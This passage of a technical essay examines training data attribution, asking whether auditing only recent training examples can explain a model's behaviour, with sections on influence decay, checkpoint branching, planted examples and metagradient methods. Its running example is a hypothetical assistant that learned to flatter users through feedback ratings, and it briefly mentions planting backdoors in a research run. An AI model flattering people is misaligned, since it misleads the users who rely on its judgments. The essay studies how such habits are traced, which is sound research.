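| The same with a 1% floor: 0.01 + 0.99 × 2^(−a/10,000) | 0.01 × 900,000 + 0.99 × 14.1 ≈ 9,014 | 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 0.99 × 14,427 ≈ 24,283 | 37% |
| Power law, exponent 0.5: a^(−0.5) | 2 × (√1,000,000 − √100,000) ≈ 1,368 | 2 × √1,000,000 ≈ 2,000 | 68% |
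| Power law, exponent 1.5: a^(−1.5) | 2 × (1/√100,000 − 1/√1,000,000) ≈ 0.0043 | 1 + 1/2^1.5 + 1/3^1.5 + … ≈ 2.61 | 0.2% |

The first two curves are hard to tell apart over much of the window. At an age of 50,000 steps, an example retains 3.1% of its influence without the floor and 4.1% with it. The floor matters because it applies to 900,000 old examples. Each has only about a hundredth of a new example's influence, so an auditor looking for the single most influential example can ignore them, but an auditor measuring the total influence of the old data cannot.

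To keep the omitted share below 1% in this example, the floor would have to be below about 0.015% of the initial effect. Experiments are far less sensitive than that. Even the more sensitive of Speck and Shepard's two final tests could have missed an effect more than half as large as the initial one.

The omitted share can also grow as the model keeps training. If the history reaches ten million steps and the window stays at 100,000, the share rises to 87% for the curve with a floor and 90% for the slower power law. It barely changes for the other two curves, because their total influence approaches a finite limit as the history grows. For a power law, this happens only if the exponent is above 1.

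Even an exponent of 1.5 doesn't guarantee that the window omits only a small share of the influence. The power laws in the table fall steeply from the first step. If influence instead follows (1 + a/3,200)^(−1.5), it takes about 1,900 steps to halve, and the window omits 13% of it.

Three curves fit the OLMo 2 measurements about equally well but give very different omitted shares. With the history and window used here, the omitted share is 0% for the straight line against log age, 40% for the power law, and 88% for the exponential with a floor.

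Whether a window is long enough depends on how quickly influence decays. The nightly assistant's ninety-day window covers 9,000 of its 73,000 steps, a slightly larger fraction than the window in the table covers. But with a half-life of 10,000 steps, it would leave out 53% of the total influence. The omitted share would be higher if the earliest examples started with a larger effect, as Wang and colleagues estimated for the warm-up phase of pretraining.

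### What accuracy on recent examples shows

Wang and colleagues also tested data value embedding in their experiment on handwritten digits. When they removed an image from only the last of three passes, the method's scores had a high rank correlation with the effects measured by retraining. This supports the method's accuracy for examples followed by at most one pass of training.

When they removed the image from all three passes, they added up the method's scores for the three uses. The correlation was high again, but this total includes the most recent use, which could hide errors in the older ones. Suppose the effects of the last pass vary twice as much from image to image as the combined effects of the first two. A method that got the last pass exactly right and gave the earlier passes random scores of realistic size would still reach a correlation of about 0.8. Removing images only from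 the first pass would avoid this problem and also measure how much influence that pass retains, which neither condition does.

Deng and colleagues tested a method that follows AdamW's own updates, measuring its accuracy for training examples of different ages. When very few steps remained, it ranked the examples in a batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates they tried. Over whole runs at a learning rate of 0.001, its correlation with retraining was only 0.21 for one small network and 0.09 for another. At 0.00001, it was 0.79 for both. A method can therefore pass a test on the latest examples and still be almost useless over the whole run, depending largely on the learning rate.

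The main cause of error also differs between recent and old examples. Near the end of training, a larger share of the usual method's error came from treating AdamW as plain gradient descent. For older examples, more of it came from the approximation that all these methods make at each step, whose errors accumulate. An auditor who fixed the optimizer problem using only a recent window could therefore have a method that looks excellent on recent examples but still fails on old ones.

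Deng and colleagues give a formula that estimates the size of the accumulated error for each example without retraining. On two small networks, its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual errors. An auditor can use the formula to find the least trustworthy scores, but not to correct them.

### Attribution within one round

Hu and colleagues check only recent examples because their agents train on new data each round. The agents use PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm in which an agent acts, stores records of what happened in a buffer, trains on them, and then collects a new buffer. Their method adapts TracIn to score each record in the current buffer for its effect on either a particular action or the agent's expected reward.

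One experiment checked the scores for reward by removing every record with a negative score from a single round and training again from the same starting agent. The filtered round consistently produced a better agent, so the negative records as a group had done harm in that round. The experiment doesn't test the ranking of individual records. It also can't measure the influence of older data, because both versions of the round start from an agent already trained on that data.

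This makes the method useful for finding what went wrong in the latest update. In a simple grid game, for example, many of the most harmful records had a training signal with the wrong sign, so the agent learned to repeat poor moves or avoid good ones.

Checking only recent examples is less useful for explaining an established behaviour. In a driving simulation, Hu and colleagues followed an agent as it learned to slow down when close behind another car. At first, the highest-scoring records paired slowing down with a good outcome or another action with a bad one. Later, the highest-scoring records came from similar traffic situations. Once the agent had almost finished learning, most scores settled near zero and were largely noise, so the records in its current buffer no longer explained why it slowed down.

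### Following an example over several rounds

Liu and colleagues extend attribution beyond one round. Their method takes the change caused by removing a record, multiplies it by the same factors as the product formula, and adds a term for the different data that the altered agent would collect. In one test, they kept the later data fixed and compared scores from their method and TracIn with the results of retraining over one to five rounds. TracIn agreed well with retraining over one round, so both methods would have passed a test limited to the latest round. Over longer periods, TracIn failed, while the new method's accuracy declined only slowly.

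They also let the altered agent collect new data, but only for two rounds. Removing a single record usually changed the agent less than chance variation in the new data did. They therefore removed 4,096 records at a time on two simulated running tasks, retraining 32 times for each of 100 random sets. The new method's rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.19 on one task and 0.22 on the other, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for TracIn. A correlation of about 0.2 after two rounds is weak evidence for claims about hundreds of rounds.

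The term for changed data made almost no difference on the running tasks. On FrozenLake, a small grid game trained with a learning rate fifty times higher, including it raised the correlation with single-record removals from 0.46 to 0.69. The lower figure has a wide margin of error, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Liu and colleagues caution that changed data may not have a small effect elsewhere.

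One of their guarantees on the method's error also holds only if the learning rate stays within a limit that is inversely proportional to the number of rounds covered. Following a record for ten times as long would cut that limit to one tenth of its value.

In practice, the method is still used over fairly short periods. Liu and colleagues used the scores to discard harmful records. Following each record for more than about five of a run's 500 rounds brought no further benefit and sometimes gave slightly worse results. When they trained a language model to write less toxic text, they followed each record for only two of 300 rounds.

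A short period can give the best results even when much of a record's effect comes later, so a record may still matter after five rounds. Liu and colleagues retrain the agent on data that an earlier version collected, and these data fit the retrained agent less well as the period gets longer. Deng and colleagues found a similar limit when they selected data by its estimated effect some steps ahead. The best distance was 5 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001. They explain that looking further ahead captures more of an example's effect but adds more error to the estimate.

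### What a limit on later reactions covers

Rege precisely defines one kind of local attribution. Suppose a learner uses an example at round t of a history with T rounds. Without the example, it would act differently and so collect different data. Rege's approximation includes this effect on the data for the next L rounds. After that, new data arrive with the probabilities they would have had under the original learner, but the learner without the example keeps training on them until round T.

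With L = 0, the result is the average influence under replay. With L = T − t, it is the influence under full recollection. For any value in between, the approximation misses only the reactions that occur more than L rounds after the example. If the relevant limits are the same in every round, the missing part is at most

B × S × D × (ρ^L + ρ^(L+1) + … + ρ^(T−t−1))

B limits how far the example moves the learner at first, and ρ limits how much of that difference each later update can preserve or amplify. S limits how strongly the data source reacts to a change in the learner, and D limits how much the expected final result can differ between the possible outcomes of a single round. If users would send the same feedback whatever the assistant had learned, S is zero and the approximation has no error. It also has no error if every outcome leads to the same final result, because D is then zero.

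Suppose B is 0.001, S and D are both 1, and 1,000 rounds follow the example. If every update shrinks the difference by at least 1%, then ρ is 0.99, and letting the data respond for L = 460 rounds keeps the error below 0.001. If the difference can persist unchanged, then ρ is 1, and the error bound at L = 460 is 0.54. The bound falls to 0.001 only when L is 999. Deep networks are closer to the second case because ρ must hold for every direction, including the flattest, where differences hardly shrink.

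L counts forward from an example, though it is easy to mistake for the length of a recent window, which counts back from the current model. In the two-parameter model, the later users' submissions and ratings are fixed, so L = 0 gives the exact answer for every example. The first user's poem still has a lasting influence, which an auditor would miss entirely if they took L = 0 to mean that only the current round matters.

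A small L also saves less work than a short window. With L = 10, an auditor assessing a rating from the assistant's first night would need to know how users would have reacted over the next ten rounds, but would still have to replay two years of updates. L bounds how long an example affects later data, and an old example can keep influencing the model even if it has no effect on later data.

Rege describes recent-buffer methods, such as Hu and colleagues', as practical stand-ins for this approximation with a small L. These methods also measure behaviour at a checkpoint soon after the example instead of at the end of training. The error bound doesn't cover that change, so it can't justify treating an example's effect on the next checkpoint as its effect on the current model.

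### Conditions for and against a window

Checking only recent examples is easiest to justify when the question is about the effects of recent training. If a developer asks which of last month's data made the assistant worse, the model from a month ago is the starting point. The developer doesn't need to assume that older examples have little influence, or that the method scores them accurately.

Questions about everything that shaped the current behaviour are harder. A recent window is a reasonable basis for answering them under these conditions:

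- Researchers have measured how influence on this particular behaviour decays, at ages well beyond the window and with similar data and training settings. The omitted share is small even if there is a floor just too low for their tests to detect.
- Recent data cover the same behaviour thoroughly enough that the model would have learned it without the old examples.
- A small number of recent examples accounts for the behaviour, and removing them together has roughly the effect that the attribution method predicts.
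- Later data depend only weakly on what the model has learned.

If the auditor also wants to use the method's scores for older examples, the method should be no less accurate for the oldest examples in the window than for newer ones. Even then, accuracy within a ninety-day window gives little assurance about scores for examples eight times as old.

Checking only recent examples fails if the influence of older ones levels off above zero. It can also fail when an earlier kind of data returns. For instance, an old rating that affects no reply during ninety days of office work may matter again afterwards.

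Changes in the rate of decay can also mislead an auditor. Suppose a model trains for 800,000 steps, with each example's influence halving every 10,000 steps, and the company then cuts the learning rate to a hundredth for another 200,000 steps. Assume that a new example's initial influence and the rate at which all examples fade are both proportional to the learning rate. New examples then start with 1% of the influence that earlier ones started with, and the half-life becomes a million steps. Checking only the last 100,000 steps would miss 93% of the total influence, while an auditor relying on the earlier half-life would expect to miss only 0.1%.

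Feedback makes it harder to separate old causes from recent ones, because users might not have given the recent ratings if older ratings hadn't shaped the model's replies. Retraining within the window doesn't remove this earlier influence, because both runs start from the same checkpoint, which was already trained on the older ratings.

The omitted-share calculation fails when a behaviour comes from a large group of examples. If none of the thousand first-night ratings has any influence on its own, they add nothing to the omitted share, even though together they account for the whole habit.

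### A new fact and an old habit

Suppose the assistant says the deadline for a poetry prize is 1 June, but its checkpoint from thirty nights ago gave last year's date. Three training conversations since then mention the new date. When the auditor removes all three and replays the 3,000 training steps from that checkpoint, the assistant gives last year's date again.

Here, checking the recent window is enough to find where the new date came from. The old checkpoint didn't give that date, the possible sources are few, and the replay is short. The auditor also removed the three conversations together, so the result doesn't depend on adding up separate scores. However, the new date could also depend on something older, such as an announcement that the model had trained on but couldn't yet reproduce. In Borkar and colleagues' work, email addresses became extractable in a similar way, after later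 training on related text. The auditor's test shows that at least one of the recent conversations was needed, but it doesn't show that they would have been enough without the older data.

Now suppose the auditor asks why the same assistant flatters people. At the start of the ninety-day window, it praised weak poems in 60 out of 100 test replies, and it now does so in 64. Removing any single rating from the window has no measurable effect. When the auditor removes all the window's ratings that favored flattery and replays the updates, the assistant praises weak poems in 50 replies.

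Together, those recent ratings therefore raised the figure by 14 points, although it rose by only 4, because some of the older habit would have faded without them. The remaining 50 points must come from the starting checkpoint or from other data in the window. If the other recent data don't encourage flattery, most of the habit is older than the window, and testing more data from those ninety days can't identify the examples that taught it.

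Even if the flattery had fallen to zero, this would show only that the assistant needed recent ratings to keep flattering. The older ratings could still have been necessary, because they created the habit that the recent ones sustained and led the assistant to write the replies that users then rated. The auditor can reasonably say which recent ratings are sustaining the habit, and a developer who only wants to stop the flattery may need nothing more. Explaining how the assistant came to flatter people requires evidence from before the window.

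## Testing whether old examples still matter

A developer who can't replay two years of updates for every old rating can still get some evidence about those from before the window. They can run a few long replays, plant test examples in the training data, experiment on smaller models, or calculate influence by working backwards through the recorded training. These methods need different records, some of which are useful only if the company started keeping them years before the question came up.

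### Branching from old checkpoints

A branch is a second training run that starts from a stored checkpoint, leaves out one example and repeats the rest of the recorded training. It needs the parameters, the optimizer's state, the learning-rate schedule and every later batch in its original order. The omitted example's place must stay empty, because moving later examples up to fill it would change every later batch.

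The amount of training a branch needs is proportional to the age of the example, so a branch from 100,000 steps back takes as much training as ten branches from 10,000 steps back. For the nightly assistant, branches from 1, 10, 100 and 730 nights back would take 841 nights of updates, and the oldest would account for 87% of that. Adding branches for younger examples therefore takes little extra training, but each additional example as old as the oldest would take almost as much as all four branches together.

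A long branch can also show how an example's influence changes with age. If the developer kept checkpoints along the way, it can compare the branch with the real model after a night, a month and a year. Ten short branches would test ten examples, but none beyond 10,000 steps. In either case, the developer can test any number of behaviours on the resulting models.

If the later batches are gone, an old checkpoint can still help show when the flattery appeared, but not whether it would have appeared without a particular rating.

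One shortcut, which needs only the current model and the old example, is to take one more gradient step on that example and measure how much more probable the tested text becomes. *LoRIF* uses this measure, called the tail-patch score, to compare attribution methods on models too large to retrain, taking the step on the examples that each method ranks highest. On GPT2-small, most methods that did well on this score also predicted the results of retraining well. But the score measures how training on an example would change the finished model now, so, like an influence function's score, it ignores how long ago the model first trained on that example.

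### Telling an effect from noise

Two training runs on the same data can produce different models, so a change seen after removing examples is evidence of their influence only if it exceeds that variation. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to retrain five or more times on the same data and average the results. It also points out that all test questions given to one run share that run's noise. If one retrained assistant happens to be more flattering, it will probably be more flattering on most of a hundred test prompts. The hundred replies are not independent measurements, so the error bar has to come from repeated runs.

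Noise between training runs can almost completely hide the effect of a single example. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) reports an experiment that retrained a small network many times, leaving out one training example each time. The outputs varied a lot from run to run, and the spread looked nearly the same whichever example was missing. Slight differences appeared only in averages over a very large number of runs, and an attribution method could predict them. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) found that random starting weights caused more of the noise than batch composition did. Runs that branch from one checkpoint avoid that source of noise, but the same paper found that individual examples have small effects in larger datasets.

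Suppose repeated runs differ with a standard deviation of σ, and removing an example changes the behaviour by δ. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about

n ≈ 16 (σ/δ)²

runs with the example and as many without it. If the rate at which the assistant praises weak poems varies by 2 percentage points between reruns, detecting a 2-point effect takes 16 runs of each kind, and detecting a half-point effect takes 256. For a rating from the first night, those 512 runs would repeat about 1,000 years of updates.

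This spread disappears if the software and hardware reproduce a run exactly. The difference between the branch and the real model is then, by definition, the example's influence on that one model. That difference may still have little to do with the example's content, since Speck and Shepard's models drifted far apart whichever text the researchers inserted. Removing a few unrelated examples of the same age would show how large a change any removal causes.

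### What sixty null results rule out

Suppose the developer picks 60 old examples at random, removes each in a separate branch and detects no effect. If a share p of all old examples had a detectable effect, the chance of picking none of them would be (1 − p)⁶⁰, which is 5% when p is 4.9%. The 95% upper bound on the share is therefore about 5%, so up to roughly 50,000 in a million old examples could still have a detectable effect.

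| Random old examples tested, none with an effect | 95% upper bound on the share with an effect | Possible number in a million | Updates to replay for the nightly assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 48,700 | 60 years |
| 300 | 1.0% | 9,900 | 300 years |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 3,000 years |

The last column uses the average age of a rating in a two-year history, which is one year. It accounts for only one run per example.

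The bound also assumes that the test catches every real effect. If it catches half of them, the bound from 60 null results rises to 9.7%. These bounds apply to the history as a whole. With five examples from each of twelve two-month periods, the bound for any single period is 45%, even if the test catches every effect.

Testing the old examples that an attribution method ranks highest is a better way to find an influential one, but the results don't bound the influence of the rest. Neither approach can detect a large effect that builds up from many tiny ones.

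### Removing whole blocks of old data

Removing a month of ratings at once can reveal an effect that removing any one rating would not, as with the thousand first-night ratings. This test needs the same records as a branch and requires one replay from the start of the month.

A developer who retrains the model without a month of conversations has to decide what to do with the training steps that used them. Skipping those steps also removes that month's weight decay and everything else the model learned from the conversations. Filling them with other conversations makes the result depend on the substitutes. To test the influence of ratings that reward flattery, it is usually cleaner to drop only those ratings and keep the rest of each batch.

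Removing one block at a time can still miss a block's influence if another block has the same effect. If the ratings from January and those from June were each enough to teach the model the habit, it would keep the habit when either month was removed. Only a run without both months would reveal their influence, and testing every pair of months in a 24-month period would take 276 runs.

To remove the largest possible block of old data, the developer takes the original model from before the first night and trains it only on the last ninety days of data. This is one of the removals that takes the least compute, because it needs only ninety nights of updates, and it requires no old data. If the new assistant flatters as much as the real one, the recent records were enough to produce the habit. The old data may still have been necessary, though, because they helped to shape those records. If the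 new assistant flatters less, the cause could be either the missing data or the shorter training, which lasted 9,000 steps instead of 73,000.

### Planting marked examples

A developer that saved nothing from earlier training can plant new examples now and track their influence over time. The examples should be harmless and easy to recognise, such as facts about invented people. The developer writes them in matched pairs, trains the model on a randomly chosen member of each pair, and compares how the model responds to the two members at every later checkpoint. The held-back members serve as the comparison, so a second training run isn't needed. This method takes almost no extra computation, but the developer has to wait two years to learn about two-year-old examples.

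To test how long a disposition lasts, the company would need to plant a disposition rather than a fact. It could pick one of twenty unusual sign-offs at random and add ratings that reward the assistant for using it in replies about gardening. The other nineteen would show how often the assistant uses such phrases without being rewarded for them, and replies about cooking would show whether the habit had spread to other topics.

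*Hubble* ran a version of this test that varied when the texts were inserted. It trained six one-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, and inserted the same kinds of text during only one half or one quarter of each run. By the end of training, the model that received the texts only in the first quarter had not memorized them. The model that received them only in the last quarter memorized more than a model that had received them throughout.

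What planted examples can't show is how earlier examples faded. A rating planted tonight will be followed by the next two years of conversations, while the assistant's first ratings were followed by early users' poems and a different rating button. The later data matter a great deal, as Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-Rank Example Associations*, found. They fine-tuned language models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on one new task at a time, 85 tasks in most of their setups, and recorded how much worse each model became at thousands of earlier training examples. A simple formula fitted the results fairly well:

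forgetting of example j after task i ≈ s × αᵢ × βⱼ

Here αᵢ is how much forgetting the new task causes in general, βⱼ is how easily the model forgets the example, and s is a constant. The formula explained between 43% and 72% of the variation in forgetting, depending on the model and the training method. Some combinations of task and example did not fit it. For example, one model forgot a group of instruction examples almost only after training on questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Neither shared wording nor gradient overlap predicted which examples a task would make the model forget. A developer therefore can't reliably convert a planted example's decay under today's data into its decay under older data just by changing α.

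Jin and Ren measured forgetting rather than loss of influence, so their formula doesn't apply directly to influence. The same difficulty still arises, because the curvature of the later data determines how quickly an example's influence fades.

How quickly a model forgets an example sometimes also depends on when the example appeared in training. Jagielski and colleagues found that their image model forgot photographs planted early in training sooner than those planted later. But their language model forgot text planted a tenth of the way through training about as quickly as text planted halfway through.

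### Ten experiments in one training run

Planting several sets of examples at once saves training runs if the sets don't affect one another. *Train Once, Answer All* reports ten experiments in a single run of 210 billion tokens. The researchers planted leaked test questions, invented facts, maths problems, backdoors and other material, which together changed 1.8% of the training tokens. The main model had 1.5 billion parameters, and its run took 15 days on eight H100 graphics processors. They repeated the experiments with models from 179 million to 2.7 billion parameters.

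The control was OLMo-2-1B, an existing public model that started from the same random weights and trained on the same batches, apart from the planted material. On questions that none of the experiments touched, the two models scored 55.5% and 55.2%, so the planted material hardly changed general performance. The run also reproduced the main findings of five earlier studies, which used separate training runs.

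To check whether the experiments interfered with each other, the researchers took a checkpoint of the control model and trained it for a few steps with about 1% of the data replaced by one experiment's material. They then measured the outcomes of all the experiments, and repeated this for each experiment in turn. The method can detect interference. When they applied it to ordinary benchmarks, training on the answers to one science test, ARC-Easy, raised the score on a related one, ARC-Challenge, by 6.2 points. They found no significant interference among the ten experiments, although the method didn't suit the one on verbatim memorization.

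A check over a few training steps can't reveal interference that builds up slowly. *Hubble* describes a check over complete training runs, which takes more compute. It used three extra models, each given only one category of inserted text, and each behaved on that category like the model given all of them. Planted dispositions would need this kind of check more than planted facts do. *Train Once, Answer All* warns that experiments aimed at similar behaviours may interfere, and a planted habit of cheerful sign-offs could easily affect how much a model flatters users.

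### Repeating the history at small scale

If the company kept its data but not its checkpoints, it can train small models on a sample of that data, with and without parts of the older data. This measures the effect of actually removing data, and using small models makes it possible to test many more removals.

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, trained 400 models of about 112 million parameters on each of three text collections. Each model was trained on a random quarter of about two million documents. For each document, they took the average accuracy on it of the models trained on it and subtracted the average accuracy of the models that were not. About 100 models were trained on any given document and 300 were not, so the same 400 models could be used to test every document. They measured a document's influence on another text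 in the same way, by comparing the two groups' accuracy on that text.

Those models made 60 passes over their data, so the results don't measure the effect of an example's age. To measure it, a developer would keep the conversations in their original order, train on them once, and leave out random parts of each month's data.

However, a small model may forget at a different rate. OLMo-1B forgot leaked test questions sooner than OLMo-7B, and the 8-billion-parameter models in *Hubble* memorized texts after fewer repetitions than the 1-billion-parameter ones. A very small model may not learn the behaviour at all, as happened with mathematical reasoning at 179 million parameters in *Train Once, Answer All*. Testing three or four sizes would show a trend, but the trend might not continue up to the size of the real assistant.

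Shortening the history causes a similar problem. Bergsma and colleagues found that retention depended on the time scale of weight decay as a fraction of the whole run. To keep that fraction the same, a history with a tenth of the steps would need the product of learning rate and weight decay to be ten times as large.

### Differentiating through the recorded run

With complete records, a developer can estimate the influence of every example at once. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, give each training example i a weight wᵢ, where 1 means that training used the example normally and 0 means that it left the example out. The final behaviour f then depends on all the weights. The calculation finds how fast f changes as each weight moves away from 1, and predicts the effect of removing a set S of examples as

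change in f ≈ − Σ ∂f/∂wᵢ (summed over the examples in S)

The method works backward through training from the final model, one step at a time. At each step, it loads the saved state and batch and calculates how the weight given to each example in the batch affected everything that followed. Unlike data value embedding, it uses the optimizer's actual updates and the true curvature of the loss. A developer who didn't save every state can regenerate the missing ones from earlier checkpoints, but only if the run is exactly reproducible.

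Ilyas and Engstrom compared the predicted effects of removing random 1% subsets of the training data with the actual effects, measured by retraining. The rank correlation was 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned on instructions. An existing method reached only 0.25 on the classifier. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), Chen, Golubovic and colleagues later reported 0.91 on a similar classifier, and 0.78 when they removed 5% of the data. Predictions are less accurate for larger removals because the method extrapolates linearly from a very small change.

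This method gives the effect of every example on one behaviour, whereas a branch gives the effect of one removal on every behaviour. One calculation takes three to five times as much compute as the training run. For the nightly assistant, that would be roughly 2,200 to 3,700 nights of updates, compared with 266,815 for branches that test one interaction from each day. In theory, the compute required grows slightly faster than the length of the run, so a long history could exceed these estimates.

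Measuring average flattery over a hundred prompts takes one calculation, but measuring the hundred answers separately takes a hundred. Chen and colleagues reduced the number of calculations by measuring mixtures of test items. With 50 calculations for 500 items, the correlation fell from over 0.99 with the full method to 0.34 for the classifier and 0.39 for a language model. The behaviour must also be differentiable. A panel's verdict on flattery is not, so the developer would need a substitute, such as how much more probability the model assigns to a flattering reply than to a plain one.

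Training also has to be smooth, meaning that small changes in the weights lead to predictable changes in the result. Many standard training routines aren't smooth. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) introduced the underlying algorithm and describes how to find smooth variants, but a developer can't switch to one after training. Ilyas and Engstrom found that it was often enough to treat the model after a few hundred steps as the starting point, though the earliest data then get no scores. The nightly assistant already starts from a trained model, so it may not need this.

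The evidence for old examples is weaker than the high correlations suggest, because both papers removed examples at random from the whole dataset and neither tested accuracy by age. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned their language model on only 2,048 examples. The straight-line approximation could easily get worse over 73,000 steps, as Deng and colleagues found for related methods at high learning rates. The method also treats the recorded data as fixed. Like other methods that add up individual scores, it would miss the influence of a redundant group such as the thousand first-night ratings.

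### What to state about a windowed test

A developer who has tested attribution only within a recent window should publish enough detail for others to judge what the results cover:

- The length of the window in training steps as well as days, and the learning rate during it.
- The ages of the examples tested, with the number at each age.
- The behaviour measured, the spread between repeated runs, and the smallest change that the test could have detected.
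- The unit of removal, such as one rating, every rating of a certain kind or a whole month, and whether anything took its place.
- Whether the altered model trained on replayed data or recollected its own.

For the nightly assistant, the company might report that it removed 60 randomly chosen ratings, one at a time, at ages from 100 to 9,000 steps, and replayed the recorded conversations. It would also say that it measured how often the assistant praised weak poems and could have detected a change of 2 points. Readers could then see that the test didn't cover ratings older than ninety days or groups of ratings, and didn't account for how users would have responded to a different assistant.
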